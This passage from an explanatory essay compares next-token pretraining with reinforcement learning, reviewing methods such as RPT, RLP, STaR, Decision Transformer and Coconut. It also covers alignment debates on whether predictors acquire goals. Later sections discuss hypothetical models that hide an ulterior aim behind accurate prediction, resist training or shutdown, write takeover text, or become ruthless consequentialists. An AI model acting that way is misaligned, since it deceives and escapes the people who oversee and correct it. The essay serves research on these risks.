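The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into separate features. One feature in the 34th of 80 layers had a correlation of 0.58 with the temporal-difference error from the Q-learning model. Because that was the best match among many features, the correlation is less informative than the effect of switching the feature off, which made Llama play worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature with the lowest correlation in the same layer didn't make its play less like a Q-learner's.

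In another test, without rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 words and had to predict the next word. Some features had a correlation of 0.60 with the error signal for learning which words tend to come up later, but only 0.18 with surprise at the next word. Switching off the feature that best matched this error signal lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. The highest possible accuracy was 25%. A signal of this form can therefore help with prediction itself, which makes it less surprising that a predictor would have one.

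The models in these studies had different training histories:

| Study | Models | Training before the test | Intervention on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, InternVL3-8B | Further training after pretraining, role of reinforcement learning not specified | None |
| Xu and colleagues, main tests | Qwen-2.5 SimpleRL-Zoo, 7B and 14B | Reinforcement learning on a base model | Value neurons set to zero |
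| Xu and colleagues, other tests | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and others | Instruction tuning for the two named models | None |
| Choi and colleagues, training runs | Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-DPO | Further training, then reinforcement learning with POISE | None |
| Demircan and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | Prediction only, by the paper's description | Features switched off or forced to a set value |

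Xu and colleagues found that two models trained from the same base model in different reinforcement learning runs shared more value neurons than expected by chance. That overlap could come from the base model or from the similar training that followed. Only the Llama study offers evidence that prediction alone is enough to produce value representations, and it concerns values the model computed from its prompt, not a standing estimate of its own success.

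### Predicting success and acting on the prediction

A model can represent how good the outcome is likely to be without choosing words to improve it. A perfect predictor of the small language still writes A first six times in ten, although its probabilities imply that starting with B is safer if the document has to end in B.

A model trained only to predict text can predict better if it estimates how well the player or writer is doing. A losing chess player is more likely to resign, and a proof that has gone wrong is more likely to continue with a correction. In such cases the estimate affects the next word, but only because it helps to predict what the writer would do.

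The existing interventions don't separate the two possibilities well. Setting neurons to zero can lower a score by removing an estimate that guides choices, or by damaging something else the task needs. Xu and colleagues also used their dopamine probe to choose among four candidates for each step of a mathematical solution. Accuracy averaged 72.3% across three models, compared with 66.1% for choosing at random. The estimate determined these choices, but only because an outside program compared the candidates and picked one.

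A better experiment would change the estimate for one option and test whether behaviour changes as researchers predicted. In the game with the apple and the orange, researchers could raise the temporal-difference feature just after Llama received a middling number of points. If the feature guides its choices, Llama should repeat the move it just made, even when another move earns more, and lowering the feature should make it switch. If the feature only records past outcomes, other measures of expected reward might change while the moves stayed the same. Changes of equal size to unrelated features would show how much of any effect comes from disturbing the network in general.

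The test should also separate an answer's chance of success from how often people write it, which questions with a popular wrong answer would do. A model may represent the correct answer as more likely to pass a check and still give the popular one. Researchers could then raise the model's estimate that a less common answer will pass, without changing how common the model takes that answer to be. This should alter the output only if the model uses the estimate in choosing its answer. Changing one without the other would be hard, so researchers would have to measure both.

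To find out what each kind of training contributes, researchers could run these tests on three copies of one base model: the original, a copy fine-tuned with log loss on a fixed set of successful answers, and a copy trained by reinforcement learning on its own answers to the same problems. If raising the value estimate changed only the third copy's choices, reinforcement learning probably created the link between estimate and choice. If it changed all three copies' choices equally, prediction would have been enough to create that link. The prompts would need careful wording, because Demircan and colleagues told Llama that it was "an optimal reinforcement learning agent", and a model that predicts text well might act on values simply because the character described in the prompt would.

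## Borderline training methods

Some methods mix prediction with reinforcement learning, for example by training on ordinary text while letting the model write out a thought before each prediction. The five tests for reinforcement learning are whether training raises a score, leaves the scores of other outputs unknown, uses the model's own outputs, gives rewards that don't depend on an output's probability, and credits an output for its later effects.

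### Reinforcement Pre-Training

In Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT; Dong, Dong et al., 2025), a model reads the beginning of an existing text, writes some reasoning and then predicts what comes next. It makes eight attempts at each position. An attempt gets a reward of 1 if the prediction exactly matches the start of the true continuation and stops at the end of a token, and 0 otherwise. GRPO then uses these rewards to update the model.

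The prefix and the right answer come from the text, as in pretraining, but the model generates the reasoning in between, which can run to about 8,000 tokens. Every reasoning token gets credit for the final match, so the horizon extends from the first of these tokens to the prediction. It goes no further because the next prefix comes from the document, whatever the model predicted. Correctly predicting several tokens gets no more reward than correctly predicting one, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to look further ahead in the text.

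RPT doesn't show how other outputs would have scored, but only because the text doesn't supply the right thought. Without the thought, RPT would be the same as the plain match reward. Under both, the model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the most likely token.

Dong and colleagues started from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. They used 4,428 competition mathematics problems with solutions, and kept only the tokens that were hard for a smaller model to predict. The table shows how often each model predicted the next token correctly in problems held back for testing.

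| Model | Easy tokens | Medium tokens | Hard tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, predicting directly | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After RPT, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

The large jump from the second row to the third comes mostly from the model learning an unfamiliar task. The gain over direct prediction is 3 to 4 percentage points, and it requires much more computation per token.

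Accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, rose from 68.9% to 71.1%. On 200 questions with checkable answers, it rose from 51.2% to 56.3%, whereas further next-token training on the same mathematics texts lowered it to 10.7%. The comparison with next-token training probably overstates RPT's advantage, since training a reasoning model to copy written solutions may overwrite its tendency to reason at length. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they used mostly mathematical text and didn't start from a base model. The experiment therefore shows that RPT can improve a reasoning model, but it doesn't show that RPT could replace pretraining.

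*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) objects that most text has several valid continuations, so matching the next token is only a proxy for reasoning well. A model that reasons sensibly and predicts "big" gets no reward if the next word in the text is "large". *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) uses the next sentence as the target instead, so the model must look further ahead, but its answer still can't change the document.

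### Rewarding a thought for improving the prediction

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, replace the match with a graded reward:

reward = log p(true token | prefix, thought) − log p(true token | prefix)

The model samples the thought and then gives the probability in the first term. The second term comes from a copy of the model that isn't given the thought. After each update, each of the copy's parameters becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value.

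Suppose the text is "So long and thanks for all", and the copy gives "all" a probability of 0.44. The model samples four thoughts about what follows "for". The thoughts and numbers here are invented.

| Thought | Probability of "all" | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the title of a Douglas Adams novel | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| People often give thanks for all of something | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
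| This is an English sentence | 0.44 | 0 | −0.14 |
| The name of a meal should come next | 0.22 | −0.69 | −1.06 |

The average reward is 0.10. Each thought's advantage is its reward minus that average, multiplied by 4/3 because the average includes the thought's own reward. If the first thought is ten tokens long, the update raises the log-probability of each of its tokens with a weight of 0.79/10, or 0.079. It lowers the log-probabilities of the tokens in the last two thoughts.

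RLP treats the reward as a constant, so the gradient reaches only the tokens of the thought, and the update doesn't directly raise the probability of "all". Ordinary pretraining would push up that token's logit by 1 − 0.44 = 0.56. The reward does depend on the parameters, because the same network makes the prediction. RLP leaves out that part of the gradient, which is the ordinary log-loss gradient with the thought added to the prefix. Predictions can still change, because thoughts and predictions share parameters.

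The no-thought probability is the same for all four thoughts, so subtracting the average removes it. If the copy had given "all" a probability of 0.9, every reward would have been negative, but the advantages would have been the same. RLP's equations therefore train the model to produce thoughts that help more than other thoughts, whether or not they help more than no thought. Hatamizadeh and colleagues say the slow copy helps prevent reward hacking, which is hard to reconcile with its probability cancelling out. The comparison with no thought is still a useful measure of whether thinking helps.

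RLP and RPT reward different thoughts when the next token is uncertain. In the small language, one thought might lead the model to give A and B their true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and another might lead it to give them 0.99 and 0.01. RLP rewards the accurate first thought more on average, because the average log-probability of the true token is −0.67 after that thought and −1.85 after the second. RPT rewards the overconfident second thought more, because a sampled prediction would match the true token 60% of the time, compared with 52% after the first.

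Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a billion tokens of general text. To save compute, they rewarded the model's thoughts about only one random token per document. They compared the trained model with the same base model after continued next-token training on the same text. The table gives average scores on mathematics and science tests.

| Model | Before later training | After identical fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
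|---|---|---|
| Original base model | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Continued next-token training | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |

Sampling thoughts takes a lot of computation, so another comparison held computation equal between RLP and next-token training. Next-token training on 6 billion tokens averaged 38.0%, while RLP on 170 million averaged 43.4%. RLP also beat RPT on the same small model, by 43.4% to 41.7% with equal amounts of input text and by 42.9% to 35.7% with equal computation.

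The largest gain came from Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, whose average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%. But after the later training stages, the RLP version led only 68.1% to 65.3%. Much of the initial gain may therefore have come from learning to reason before answering, which the later stages also teach.

Both methods predict the same text as pretraining, and the prediction cannot change the text that follows. But the thought is an action in the ordinary reinforcement learning sense, because the model samples it, the text contains no correct version of it, and it changes the context for the prediction. Patel's phrase about one-token episodes also fits these methods badly, since an episode covers one token of text but may contain thousands of tokens of thought.

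### Training on successful outputs

A model can also learn from its own outputs with ordinary log loss. In STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a model writes out reasoning and an answer for many questions. The trainer discards the attempts with wrong answers, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and repeats. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) used STaR to train GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. It reached 72.5% on a test of common sense, close to the 73.0% of a model 30 times larger trained to answer directly.

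Zelikman and colleagues describe STaR as an approximation to a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, give a short proof of the connection. Suppose the current model writes N outputs and N₊ of them succeed. The REINFORCE estimate is

(1/N) · Σ Rᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

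where yᵢ is the output for prompt xᵢ and Rᵢ is its reward. Failures have a reward of 0, so they drop out of the sum. Fine-tuning on the successes moves the parameters along the average of the same terms:

(1/N₊) · Σ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ), over successes only

The REINFORCE and fine-tuning updates point in the same direction and differ only by the factor N₊/N, the fraction of sampled documents that succeed. In the small language, where ending in B counts as success, the REINFORCE derivative for q, the probability of starting with A, was −0.5. If three of ten sampled documents are AB and four are BB, seven succeed, so fine-tuning divides the same sum by 7 instead of 10, which gives −0.71.

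This equivalence holds for one update on fresh samples. If the trainer keeps fitting the same seven successes, q settles at 3/7 (0.43), the share of those documents that start with A. A policy gradient with new samples at each step would keep lowering q towards zero if the second token still followed the language's probabilities. Filtered training also keeps lowering q only if the model writes new documents for each round. q then falls from 0.60 to 0.43, 0.27 and 0.16.

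Corrêa and colleagues extend the proof to training data that include successes from older models. If a share λ of the data comes from an older model that succeeds as often as the current one, each successful output has an effective reward proportional to

(1 − λ) + λ · (older model's probability / current model's probability)

When λ is 0.5, a solution has an effective reward of 1.5 if the current model is half as likely to write it as the older model was, and 0.75 if the current model is twice as likely. The reward falls as the model becomes more likely to write the solution, instead of being fixed at 0 or 1, much like the importance weight that turns log loss into a policy gradient. When λ is 1, the formula describes ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed set of successes. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that their whole procedure is a special case of REINFORCE, but that is true only if the definition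 of REINFORCE allows rewards that depend on the current model's probabilities.

Their experiments also use more than the single update covered by the proof. They asked Qwen3 4B to solve 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains, and a program checked the plans. For each new generation, they fine-tuned the original model on successful plans from all earlier generations, keeping only the shortest plan for each task.

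| Domain | Tasks solved by the original model | Tasks solved after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks) | 52 | 154 |
| Rovers (planning robot missions on Mars) | 41 | 206 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes to targets) | 33 | 97 |

When Corrêa and colleagues skipped the filtering in Blocksworld, the fifth generation solved 79 tasks, up from 52. Some of the improvement therefore doesn't depend on reward, and they suggest that the models became more familiar with the task format. Filtering still made a big difference, with 356 training examples instead of 4,017. They tested the models on the same tasks they had used to collect solutions, so the totals are a poor guide to performance on new tasks. But the later generations found longer plans, up to about 35 steps in Blocksworld compared with mostly 20 or fewer at first.

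People can also do the filtering. Those who publish a model's answers tend to choose the ones that worked, so developers who later train on the published answers apply a reward that nobody wrote down, even if they only intended to train a predictor.

### Asking a predictor for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) applies next-token prediction to records of actions and rewards. Each step of a recorded episode is labelled with the return that followed it. The model reads the return, the state and the earlier steps, and predicts the recorded action. Training uses log loss for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones, without a value function or bootstrapping. To run the model, the operator enters a high target return and subtracts each reward from that target as it arrives.

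Chen and colleagues illustrate this with random walks through a network, in which the walker loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Most of the recorded walks are indirect, but their labels distinguish short routes from long ones. When asked for the highest possible return at each node, the model can combine parts of different walks into a shortest path that may not appear in the records.

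On nine standard robot-control datasets, Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, where 100 is an expert's score. Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), which learns action values from the same kind of fixed data, averaged 63.9, and plain imitation averaged 46.4. Results on four Atari games were mixed: Decision Transformer beat CQL at Breakout but scored only 15 at Qbert, where CQL scored 104. Chen and colleagues also found that imitating only the best episodes could match or beat other methods when data were plentiful, so part of Decision Transformer's advantage may come from picking out good examples.

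In the small language, a model asked for a document that ends in B would start with A with probability 3/7, the same as if it had been fitted once to the successful documents. The request selects from what people or earlier systems already did, and the model makes no new attempts that it could learn from.

This selection can favor actions that succeeded by luck, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) argues with a simple gambling task. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 1, while a gamble gives 1 or −10 with equal probability. If the records contain both actions equally often, two thirds of the episodes with a return of 1 used the safe action, so a model asked for a return of 1 gambles one time in three. Its average return is −0.83, although the safe action would always give 1, and more data of the same kind wouldn't help. Text is less prone to this problem because the model chooses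 every token that follows the prompt.

Decision Transformer has a long horizon because its labels add up later rewards, but its training never credits the model's own actions for their effects. It fails the test about learning from its own outputs. CQL also fails, yet most researchers call it reinforcement learning, so that test alone is too strict as a definition. The clearer difference is that CQL looks for the action with the highest estimated value, while Decision Transformer reproduces how often each action appears in the records for a given return.

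### Thoughts made of numbers

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought, which lets a model reason without writing words. Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input in place of a token. Training starts with written reasoning steps and gradually replaces them, from the first onwards, with continuous thoughts. The loss covers only the remaining text, so the continuous thoughts have no targets of their own, unlike the hidden steps in latent lookahead.

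No sampling happens between thoughts, so the gradient from the answer passes back through all of them, as in a recurrent network. With six thoughts, each example needs seven sequential passes through the model. Each thought affects later inputs, and training assigns credit for that effect using derivatives rather than returns. The derivatives show how to adjust each thought, so the model doesn't try different ones to see which works.

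Hao and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 with grade-school mathematics and ProsQA, a puzzle about finding a path through a network of logical statements.

| Training | Mathematics | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's schedule with blank tokens instead of thoughts | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut without the gradual schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |

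The continuous thoughts clearly helped in mathematics. On ProsQA, blank tokens did almost as well, so most of the gain came from the schedule. The last row also shows that a gradient through the thoughts isn't enough for a model to learn to use them.

On ProsQA, Hao and colleagues interrupted Coconut's thoughts and looked at the probabilities the model gave to the concepts it might name next, which they interpret as an implicit value function. In one example, the leading option after one thought had a probability of 0.33, but after two thoughts the model gave 0.87 to a concept on a different branch. That looks like a search among several paths, although the training target was the recorded reasoning, not a reward. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) are more sceptical in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, where they found that disturbing Coconut's thoughts had little effect on its answers and that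 the method encouraged shortcuts.

Reinforcement learning on such thoughts needs an extra step, because a Coconut thought is a fixed result of the input and so has no probability for a policy gradient to raise. *SLPO* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2026) creates variety by randomly switching off parts of the network. It runs each step several times, fits a bell curve to the results, and uses the curve to calculate how likely the thought that occurred was. If one number in a thought averages 1.0 across runs but was 1.2 in an attempt that gave the right answer, the update moves the average towards 1.2.

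This raised the share of simple arithmetic problems that a Coconut version of Llama-3.2-1B solved at least once in eight attempts from 45.0% to 57.1%. Single-attempt accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose only from 21.2% to 22.4%. *Latent Reasoning with Normalizing Flows* (2026) instead builds a model whose continuous thoughts have exact probabilities, so a policy gradient applies directly. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies next-token rewards to models that repeat their internal computation before each prediction.

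### The methods against the five tests

The answers depend partly on what counts as the output. In this table, the output is the thought for methods that have one, the whole response for filtered training, and the predicted token or action for all other methods.

| Method | Raises a score | Leaves other outputs' scores open | Learns from its own outputs | Reward ignores the output's probability | Credits later effects |
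|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| RPT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the prediction |
| RLP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the prediction |
| Filtered training, one update on fresh outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the response |
| Filtered training with older models' outputs | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes, within the response |
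| Decision Transformer | Yes | No | No | No | Only through recorded returns |
| Coconut | Yes | Partly: derivatives score small changes | Yes, without sampling | Thoughts have no probability | Yes, through derivatives |
| SLPO | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, up to the answer |

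## Whether pure prediction can produce goal-directed behaviour

RPT and RLP credit a sampled thought for its effect on a later prediction. Ordinary pretraining doesn't credit outputs this way, and some researchers conclude that a model trained only to predict text can't acquire goals about the world, or at least not easily. Behaviour is goal-directed if it changes in whatever way is needed to bring about some outcome. For example, a chess player aiming for checkmate changes plans when the opponent defends in a new way.

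The argument that pure prediction can't produce goal-directed behaviour has two premises. The first is that training on fixed text is consequence-blind, meaning it never makes an output more likely because of that output's effects. The second is that a system learns to pursue outcomes in the world only if training favours outputs for their effects. The first premise holds as long as the model's outputs can't influence the text it is scored on, but the second is much weaker.

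### What the objective leaves open

A training objective determines which outputs score well, but not what kind of computation produces them. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) compares pretraining to evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction. Someone solving a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can keep a vow of celibacy with a brain that evolved for reproduction. Similarly, a network that learned by predicting tokens needn't contain anything like a wish to predict tokens.

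This is a good reason not to infer a model's aims from its loss function, but it is weak evidence that pretraining produces aims at all. Genes survived or disappeared depending on what happened to whole organisms, so evolution did select behaviour for its effects.

Imitation poses a more direct problem for the second premise. Much of the training text records people pursuing goals, and to predict a negotiator's next offer well, a model has to work out which offers would serve the negotiator. A commenter on a post by gwern concludes that training on existing text makes a model somewhat goal-directed, though less so than repeatedly reinforcing the model's own samples does. The commenter adds that log loss mostly rewards covering all the possibilities, so it puts less emphasis on goal-directed reasoning.

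Goals could also arise from how a network uses its limited computation. Some alignment researchers expect that very large predictors will eventually select what to compute and what to store by forecasting the results of each option, because this could work better than fixed rules. Gradient descent would then favour networks that reason this way. The argument is speculative. The reasoning it describes would serve prediction, so the argument alone gives no reason to expect goals about anything outside the network.

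### Goals that belong to the character

In Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), janus accepts that predictors produce goal-directed text but assigns the goals to the characters. The post calls a model trained on prediction a simulator and calls the people and processes in its text simulacra. janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics, which govern a student taking a test but aren't blamed for the student's wrong answers. The network stays the same even when a character disappears between scenes or several characters in one story have conflicting goals.

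janus concludes that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power, and calls this the "prediction orthogonality thesis". janus also rejects the idea of a hidden role-player who cares about predicting text. Such an agent would have reason to write predictable text, improve itself and resist being shut down. Training encourages none of this, and janus had seen no evidence of it.

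One weakness of the physics comparison is that physical laws operate without inferring what situation they apply to. A language model sees perhaps a page of text and has to infer who is writing, what they know and what they are trying to do. The post acknowledges that text leaves much of this open. The network therefore does a good deal of inference that isn't part of any character's thinking, and the simulator view explains little about how it does this.

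The output can still be harmful when the goal is assigned to a character. If a program sends whatever emails the model writes, a simulated fraudster can cheat people as effectively as a real one. The post treats the behaviour of characters as the main way a model can do good or harm.

### One chess game

Suppose a base model continues the record of a chess game. White is to move and can win by sacrificing the queen. Strong players find this move nine times in ten, and beginners find it one time in ten. Given the record so far, White is equally likely to be either. An accurate predictor gives the sacrifice a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The probability rises to 0.9 if the heading lists White as a strong player and falls to 0.1 if it lists White as a beginner.

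When a model trained on chess records generates a game, the character White aims at checkmate. The model, however, was trained to assign a high probability to whatever move the record contained, including blunders. What the model itself aims at, if anything, is a separate question. It generates both players' moves, so its outputs serve opposite goals on alternate turns, as they would if it wrote both the buyer's and the seller's lines in a negotiation.

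A hidden aim could still cause visible departures from accurate prediction. Suppose White later falls into a losing position where one player in ten would resign, ending the record. The table shows what different aims would lead to if they fully controlled the output.

| What the model itself aims at | A beginner's chance of the sacrifice | White resigns the lost position | Black's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
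| Nothing beyond an accurate forecast | One in ten | One time in ten | As good as Black's earlier play suggests |
| Text that is easy to predict | Depends on how predictable the game would become | Almost always | Whichever make the rest most predictable |
| A win for White | Certain | Never | Deliberately weak |

A weak aim would produce only a slight bias, and slight biases can also come from poor training. Researchers would therefore need to find the same bias across many positions, and preferably in other kinds of text too.

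The example also shows how prediction differs from purposeful play after a mistake. Suppose the heading doesn't give White's strength, and the program samples some other move instead of the sacrifice. That move is evidence that White is a beginner, so the model's probability that White is strong falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If White gets another winning chance of the same difficulty, the probability of taking it is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Someone trying to win would look just as hard the second time. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a DeepMind report, makes the general point that conditioning on everything observed so far is optimal for prediction under log loss but doesn't necessarily produce purposeful behaviour.

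### Predicting people who are less able than the predictor

The model in the example can represent the winning sacrifice and still predict that a beginner will miss it. This is close to the main point of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023), where "GPTs" are language models trained on next-token prediction. An actress who correctly guesses which mistakes you would make, and then acts them out, is less error-prone than you are.

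Yudkowsky argues that predicting text can demand more ability than writing it. A web page might list products of two primes, each followed by the primes themselves. The list's author only had to multiply 89 by 97, but a model that has just read 8633 must factor it to predict the 89. Scientific papers report results that their authors couldn't have predicted, and people spend hours on passages that a model has to predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. The training signal therefore doesn't run out when a model reaches human ability. Yudkowsky also infers that a system trained on such a different task would be unlikely to think as people do.

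A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted its conclusion about ability but not its comparison between the tasks that humans and GPTs face. The commenter argued that human brains also predict what their senses will report, and that doing this perfectly would be just as hard as predicting the internet perfectly. Neither people nor models come close to perfect prediction, so what they learn depends on their limits and design as well as on the task. For example, a model with limited capacity would waste it by trying to factor large numbers internally. Yudkowsky replied that he was answering people who thought that imitating human text couldn't teach abilities humans lack, and agreed that a comparison of the two tasks in the abstract would be false.

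That reply defends the claim about ability but weakens the support for the inference about alien thinking. As another commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected, the title describes the models themselves, but the argument is about their training task.

Neither version establishes that a predictor has goals. One critic in the same discussion argued that even an extremely capable predictor would make a prediction error if it wrote text designed to take over the world, since none of its sources would have written that text. The critic allowed an exception for a model that predicts that its own output will appear in the training data. The reply was that this argument assumes training produces a model that does what it was trained to do. Both points seem right, since the objective doesn't favour such text, and a low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee what the model will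 do elsewhere.

### How much room calibration leaves

An alignment writer known as porby accepts that models look ahead but argues that they have little room to adjust their outputs to make later tokens easier to predict, because each prediction has its own loss pulling it towards the true frequencies. If two continuations are equally common and one would make the next sentence easier to predict, raising that one's probability from 0.5 to 0.6 adds about 0.02 nats to the current loss and, as in the three-document language, saves nothing later. In porby's terms, such a model has myopic action without myopic perception.

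Porby agrees that training can divide a model's computation between current and later tokens, but maintains that the output should stay unbiased.

The argument depends more on the absence of a benefit from steering than on the size of the penalty for bias. A small bias adds very little loss, only 0.0002 nats for shifting a calibrated probability from 0.5 to 0.51. If training did credit an output for its later effect, and writing the easier continuation reduced later loss by 0.4 nats, the best probability for that continuation would rise from 0.5 to about 0.6. Calibration would limit the bias but wouldn't prevent it, so the argument against steering holds only while the outputs don't influence the text used to score them.

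*Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* makes a second argument, that log loss leaves room for fewer unintended goals than a sparse reward does. A reward for winning a chess game gives one number for perhaps forty decisions, and many different aims could have produced the same win. Log loss scores each predicted move immediately against a known answer, and does the same across every kind of text. In a comment on the same post, porby says that a suitable reward function could give reinforcement learning similar gradients, so there "isn't a fundamental difference in kind". On this view, the density and immediacy of the feedback are what matter.

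Even dense feedback constrains only the model's outputs on training text. A model that predicted well as a means to some other end would give the same outputs as an honest predictor for as long as that served its purpose, so both would have the same loss. porby considers cases where an agent inside the model manages to resist training esoteric, rather than a natural result of training. That is plausible for prediction alone, since something would have to give rise to the other goal and the extra reasoning would use capacity. But it is a judgement about which networks training tends to find, and dense feedback doesn't prove it.

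Porby calls a system goal-agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the state of the world. A commenter on *FAQ what the heck is goal agnosticism* thought such systems were plausible and useful, but warned that a very powerful one could still cause an accidental loss of control.

### Whether a predictor can learn to avoid its own mistakes

Prediction may also fail to teach the long chains of reasoning that pursuing a goal requires. In *Goal oriented cognition in "a single forward pass"*, habryka and dxu discuss what a model can learn when its training scores one token at a time. A forward pass is one run through the network, which produces one set of next-token probabilities.

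According to dxu, a system has something like a goal when it is easier to describe the outcome it reaches than to list rules for every step. Fixed rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe. More complicated settings have many more possible paths, and dxu expects reasoning about outcomes to beat fixed rules there unless it takes too much computation.

Habryka worries that a model only copies the results of human reasoning, whereas people learned to reason through feedback over many steps. If a long problem will drop out of the stretch of text the model can read, restating it every few thousand tokens would help. But people rarely need to do this, so a predictor won't do it more often than they do. If something disrupts the model's reasoning, nothing in pretraining shows it the consequences, and it will make the same mistake every time. Habryka calls such a model a 1-token reasoner.

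In response, dxu points to AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go. Its network learned to match the move probabilities from a search through 800 positions. The network gives probabilities only for the next move, but it presumably has to do something like looking ahead to match the search. The network also keeps improving the program's play in searches much larger than 800 positions. By analogy, dxu thinks a language model is very unlikely to learn a kind of reasoning that stops working beyond the length of its training texts.

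The analogy is good evidence that local targets can teach lookahead, but AlphaZero had an advantage that pretraining lacks. Its search started from the network's own judgements and improved on them, so each round of training corrected the network's own mistakes. A predictor trained on human text can learn from corrections of human mistakes, and so write "wait, that's wrong" where a person would, but the text doesn't contain corrections of errors that only the model makes.

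Habryka said that transformers choose each token greedily, even when this makes the overall task harder. A commenter pointed out that, by the chain rule of probability, sampling each token from the model's probabilities gives the same result as sampling whole texts from its learned distribution. Habryka replied that the claim was about incentives, and that pretraining doesn't encourage an unlikely token that would make later ones easier to get right, such as a reminder or an intermediate step in a long addition.

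The chess game shows that both are right. The model takes the second win with probability 0.82 if it found the first and 0.18 if it missed the first. The average is 0.5, the same as the rate among the recorded players, so sampling hasn't distorted the distribution of games. But after a mistake, the model plays worse than a player with the same knowledge of chess who is trying to win.

The two agree that a little reinforcement learning might change this. Habryka guesses that a few hundred to a thousand examples could teach a model to restate its problem.

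### Observations that become behaviour

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, thinks imitation explains most of what pretrained models do. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he writes that pretraining "magically transmutes observations into behavior". When the next letter in the training text is "a", the model becomes more likely to output "a" in that context. Human brains don't turn observations into behaviour this directly, because predicting what someone else will say involves expecting sounds, whereas speaking requires sending commands to your own mouth.

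In Byrnes's account, people imitate each other only because they want to. You might take up skateboarding because someone you admire does it, or avoid it because someone you despise does. Seeing a man queue for ice cream teaches you how to get some, but you won't join the queue unless you already want ice cream. A pretrained model copies people without any such motive. It also picks up their habits and apparent desires, so Byrnes expects its kind behaviour to be mostly what it looks like, not a cover for a hidden plan.

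Whether predictive knowledge turns into behaviour also depends on how people run the model. If they used the same network only to score documents, and not to generate text, its knowledge of how fraudsters write would not result in fraud.

Byrnes estimates that imitation accounts for about 99% of the explanation when a language model does something impressive. To illustrate, he guesses that an untrained network would write a difficult proof with probability 10⁻⁵⁰, a pretrained one with probability 0.1%, and one that had also completed all the later training with probability 30%. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining supplies about 95% of the improvement. But the later training cuts the expected number of attempts from a thousand to about three, so which stage matters more depends on the purpose. Byrnes also notes that models don't always generalise as people do and that much of their training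 text is fiction.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes contrasts imitation with consequentialism, which means having desires about the future and searching for actions that fulfil them. He expects consequentialist AI to be ruthless by default, and thinks only consequentialism can take AI far beyond human knowledge. A commenter objected that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate how they invent things. People pursue goals without being ruthless, so an imitator might make discoveries while keeping human restraint.

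Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed box. To make progress comparable to that of human history, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that errors would pile up unless this selection depended on consequences, and that the selection would gradually replace pretraining as the main influence on the models. He also thinks models can imitate someone before and after a month of studying a new subject, but not the process of learning itself. The commenter replied that this is a failure of current models to imitate people, not a limit on imitation, which seems a fair criticism. Models could also select ideas by their consequences without being ruthless, if they applied human standards.

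### Disagreements about words and about behaviour

Whether to call a language model a simulator, a predictor or an imitator is largely a question of words. Yudkowsky rejects the label "simulator", which janus chose, but both hold that a predictor can become more capable than any of the writers it learned from. Whether a character's goals are "really" the model's is also partly a question of words, since two people could answer differently and still expect the same next move in the chess game.

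In other disagreements, the two sides predict different behaviour. A model that steered towards predictable text would resign lost games more often than people do, but janus and porby expect no such bias from training on fixed text. Habryka expects a pure predictor to gain little from reasoning at greater length, while dxu expects its reasoning to extend well beyond the lengths it trained on. Researchers could test this with problems whose solutions take more text than any training document contains. Byrnes and the commenter disagree about whether imitators could keep making discoveries without new human text. Byrnes and Yudkowsky also disagree about how closely a model's thinking resembles that of the people it predicts, which would matter most in situations unlike any in the training text.

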